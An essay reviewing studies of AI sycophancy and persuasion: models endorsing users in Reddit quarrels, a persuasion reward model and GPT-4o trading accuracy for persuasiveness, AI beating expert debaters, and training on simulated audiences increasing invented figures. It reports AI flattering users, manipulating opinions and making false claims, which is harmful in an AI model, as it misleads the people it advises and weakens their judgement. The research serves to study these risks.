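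The researchers then used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on who was in the wrong. Members had voted against the poster in all 2,000, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. As The Decoder reports, the top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention commendable and regretted the lack of bins.

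The models do seem to favour the user, because they endorsed 87% of actions in ordinary requests for advice, which a model answering at random would not do. The result for these posters does not show this by itself, since a model answering at random would also side with about half of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma in which the forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower the flattered participants' ratings were on a seven-point scale.

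| Rating | Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's tone | Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's supposed author | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

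These figures compare endorsement with criticism, so they do not show how much of the gap came from flattery hardening people's positions and how much from criticism softening them. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as endorsement. No forum had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who later made amends.

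One experiment separated liking from influence. The researchers showed participants the same text but told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it higher and trusted its author more, but the endorsement affected judgement of the quarrel just as much among those who thought it came from an AI. A developer who looked only at ratings would therefore miss some of a model's influence.

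### From users' preference to the next model

If users rate flattering advice more highly, training on their ratings should produce more of it. In the experiment on real conflicts, the margin of error suggests that quality ratings varied by about 1.4 points within each group. A randomly chosen flattered participant would then rate the adviser higher than a randomly chosen criticised participant would about 59% of the time. If raters also preferred flattering replies to critical ones 59% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise a model's rate of endorsement from 50% to roughly 86%.

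Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. Their experiments support the claim that people prefer a flattering adviser. They did not train a model on those preferences or test whether people who then used it became less willing to apologise. Meta's trial with hearts came closer to testing the effect of such training, but it did not measure whether the chatbot took users' side in quarrels.

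Each participant also saw only one kind of adviser. Someone comparing an endorsement with a criticism side by side might notice the flattery and choose differently, so these ratings are better evidence about thumbs-up buttons than about paid comparisons.

### Training a model to change minds

A reward model can also learn to predict persuasion instead of preference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system chose the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness from at least 12 candidates, a method called best-of-N selection.

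In the study, nearly 77,000 UK adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with political statements, before and after talking to a model that argued for a set position. The researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who had no such conversation. They also had an AI system check the models' factual claims, and its verdicts correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

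| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the persuasion reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025, compared with August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to invent information (Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters) | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

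The persuasion reward model raised a small open model's effect from roughly 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It made much less difference to leading commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter.

Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and extra false claims gave no advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most persuasive models used many facts and figures, and became less accurate as they did so. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

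The comparison between versions of GPT-4o is the study's closest evidence on whether ordinary training makes a model more persuasive, because OpenAI, rather than the researchers, had changed the model. But the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so preference training is only one possible reason the newer version was more persuasive. The rest of the study shows that training a model to persuade makes it more persuasive, but doesn't show that training it to please raters has the same effect.

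### Debaters, canvassers and AI

Later experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss political questions by text with a human or an AI, without telling them which. The debaters chose the topics, and the best performers in most groups could win £1,000.

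| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage appears to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When it was limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants enjoyed the slower version less and felt they had learned less from it, so liking and persuasion fell together in this case.

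People's belief in what the AI said was only weakly related to its accuracy. Those who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the AI had made things up (correlation 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is the strongest evidence here that listeners cannot check what they hear, and it suggests that their ratings would do little to prevent a persuasive model from making false claims.

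The researchers also tested behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7p. Participants might have been less willing to give from their own savings than from a small bonus they had just received.

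Most of the effect on opinions later faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

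The researchers had told these models to persuade. An assistant that has only learned to please has no position of its own and may argue for whatever the user already thinks.

### Winning over a simulated audience

Companies and campaigns do have positions to argue for, and they can train a model on what wins customers or votes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two open 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

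For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two texts, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members who each chose one. The model then learned to imitate the majority's choice, and in one version of the training it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives results for that version.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Texts with false or unsupported claims, before and after |
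|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |

The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, so the rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts becomes "188.6% more disinformation". For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in populist language, which was larger than Llama's. The absolute rates remained low, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer unsupported claims.

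For elections and social media, a text counted as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. This test would flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a lie without numbers. In one quite serious example, though, a news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

The simulated audience is the weakest part of the experiment. Its members included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the models won by similar or larger margins. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average, so the rise in invented figures depended partly on who was judging.

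Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated 55.9%, which gives the simulation some support. El and Zou did not repeat this test for votes or social media. The test also measured which pitch made people more likely to buy, not whether they believed the false claims or would still have wanted the product after learning the truth. Real customers can look up a product or return it, and El and Zou accept that such feedback might discourage made-up claims.

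### One speaker in millions of private conversations

Aristotle expected true claims to be easier to believe, but in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. This doesn't refute him, because the participants heard only one side, whereas Athenians in the assembly could hear a rival speaker before they voted. It does suggest that his confidence in listeners depended on having an opponent in the debate. Competition alone is not enough, because El and Zou set rival texts side by side and the contest sometimes rewarded invented figures. Their texts were written without replying to each other, unlike Diodotus's speech, which was a reply to Cleon's.

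The other party to a quarrel is also missing from a private chat, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. The Reddit forum works more like an assembly, since posters hear from many people who do not depend on their approval. But a forum has its own prejudices, and Plato thought a crowd's shouting made it harder to judge well. People who are wrong may find it easier to admit it when they are alone with an honest adviser.

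Because conversations with an assistant are private, it can also flatter people in ways an orator could not. If two flatmates argue about the cleaning and each asks the same assistant who is right, it can agree with both. A speaker who did that in front of them would persuade neither. Such a model could make people on each side of a dispute more certain and less willing to apologise without moving public opinion in any direction.

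A model that argues for the same position in every conversation is much more like an orator, and its listeners' judgements are not independent even though each hears it separately. Suppose each of a million voters, deciding independently, has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two policies. By Condorcet's arithmetic, the majority is almost certain to be right. If one voter in ten instead takes the wrong answer from the same model, the expected share who are right falls to 49.5%, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies supplying it could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

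The private speaker's advantage seems to come much more from conversation than from knowing the listener, which Socrates expects of the ideal speaker in the *Phaedrus*. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Giving the models information about people's opinions and backgrounds added less than one point to the effect.

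The delay before a vote may protect modern voters better than it protected the Athenians. The assembly voted soon after the speeches, so a speaker needed to sway it only for an afternoon, and it took a second debate to save the men of Mytilene. An election may come months after a conversation with a model, when most of the effect has faded. But people can talk to an assistant every day, including polling day, and these experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.
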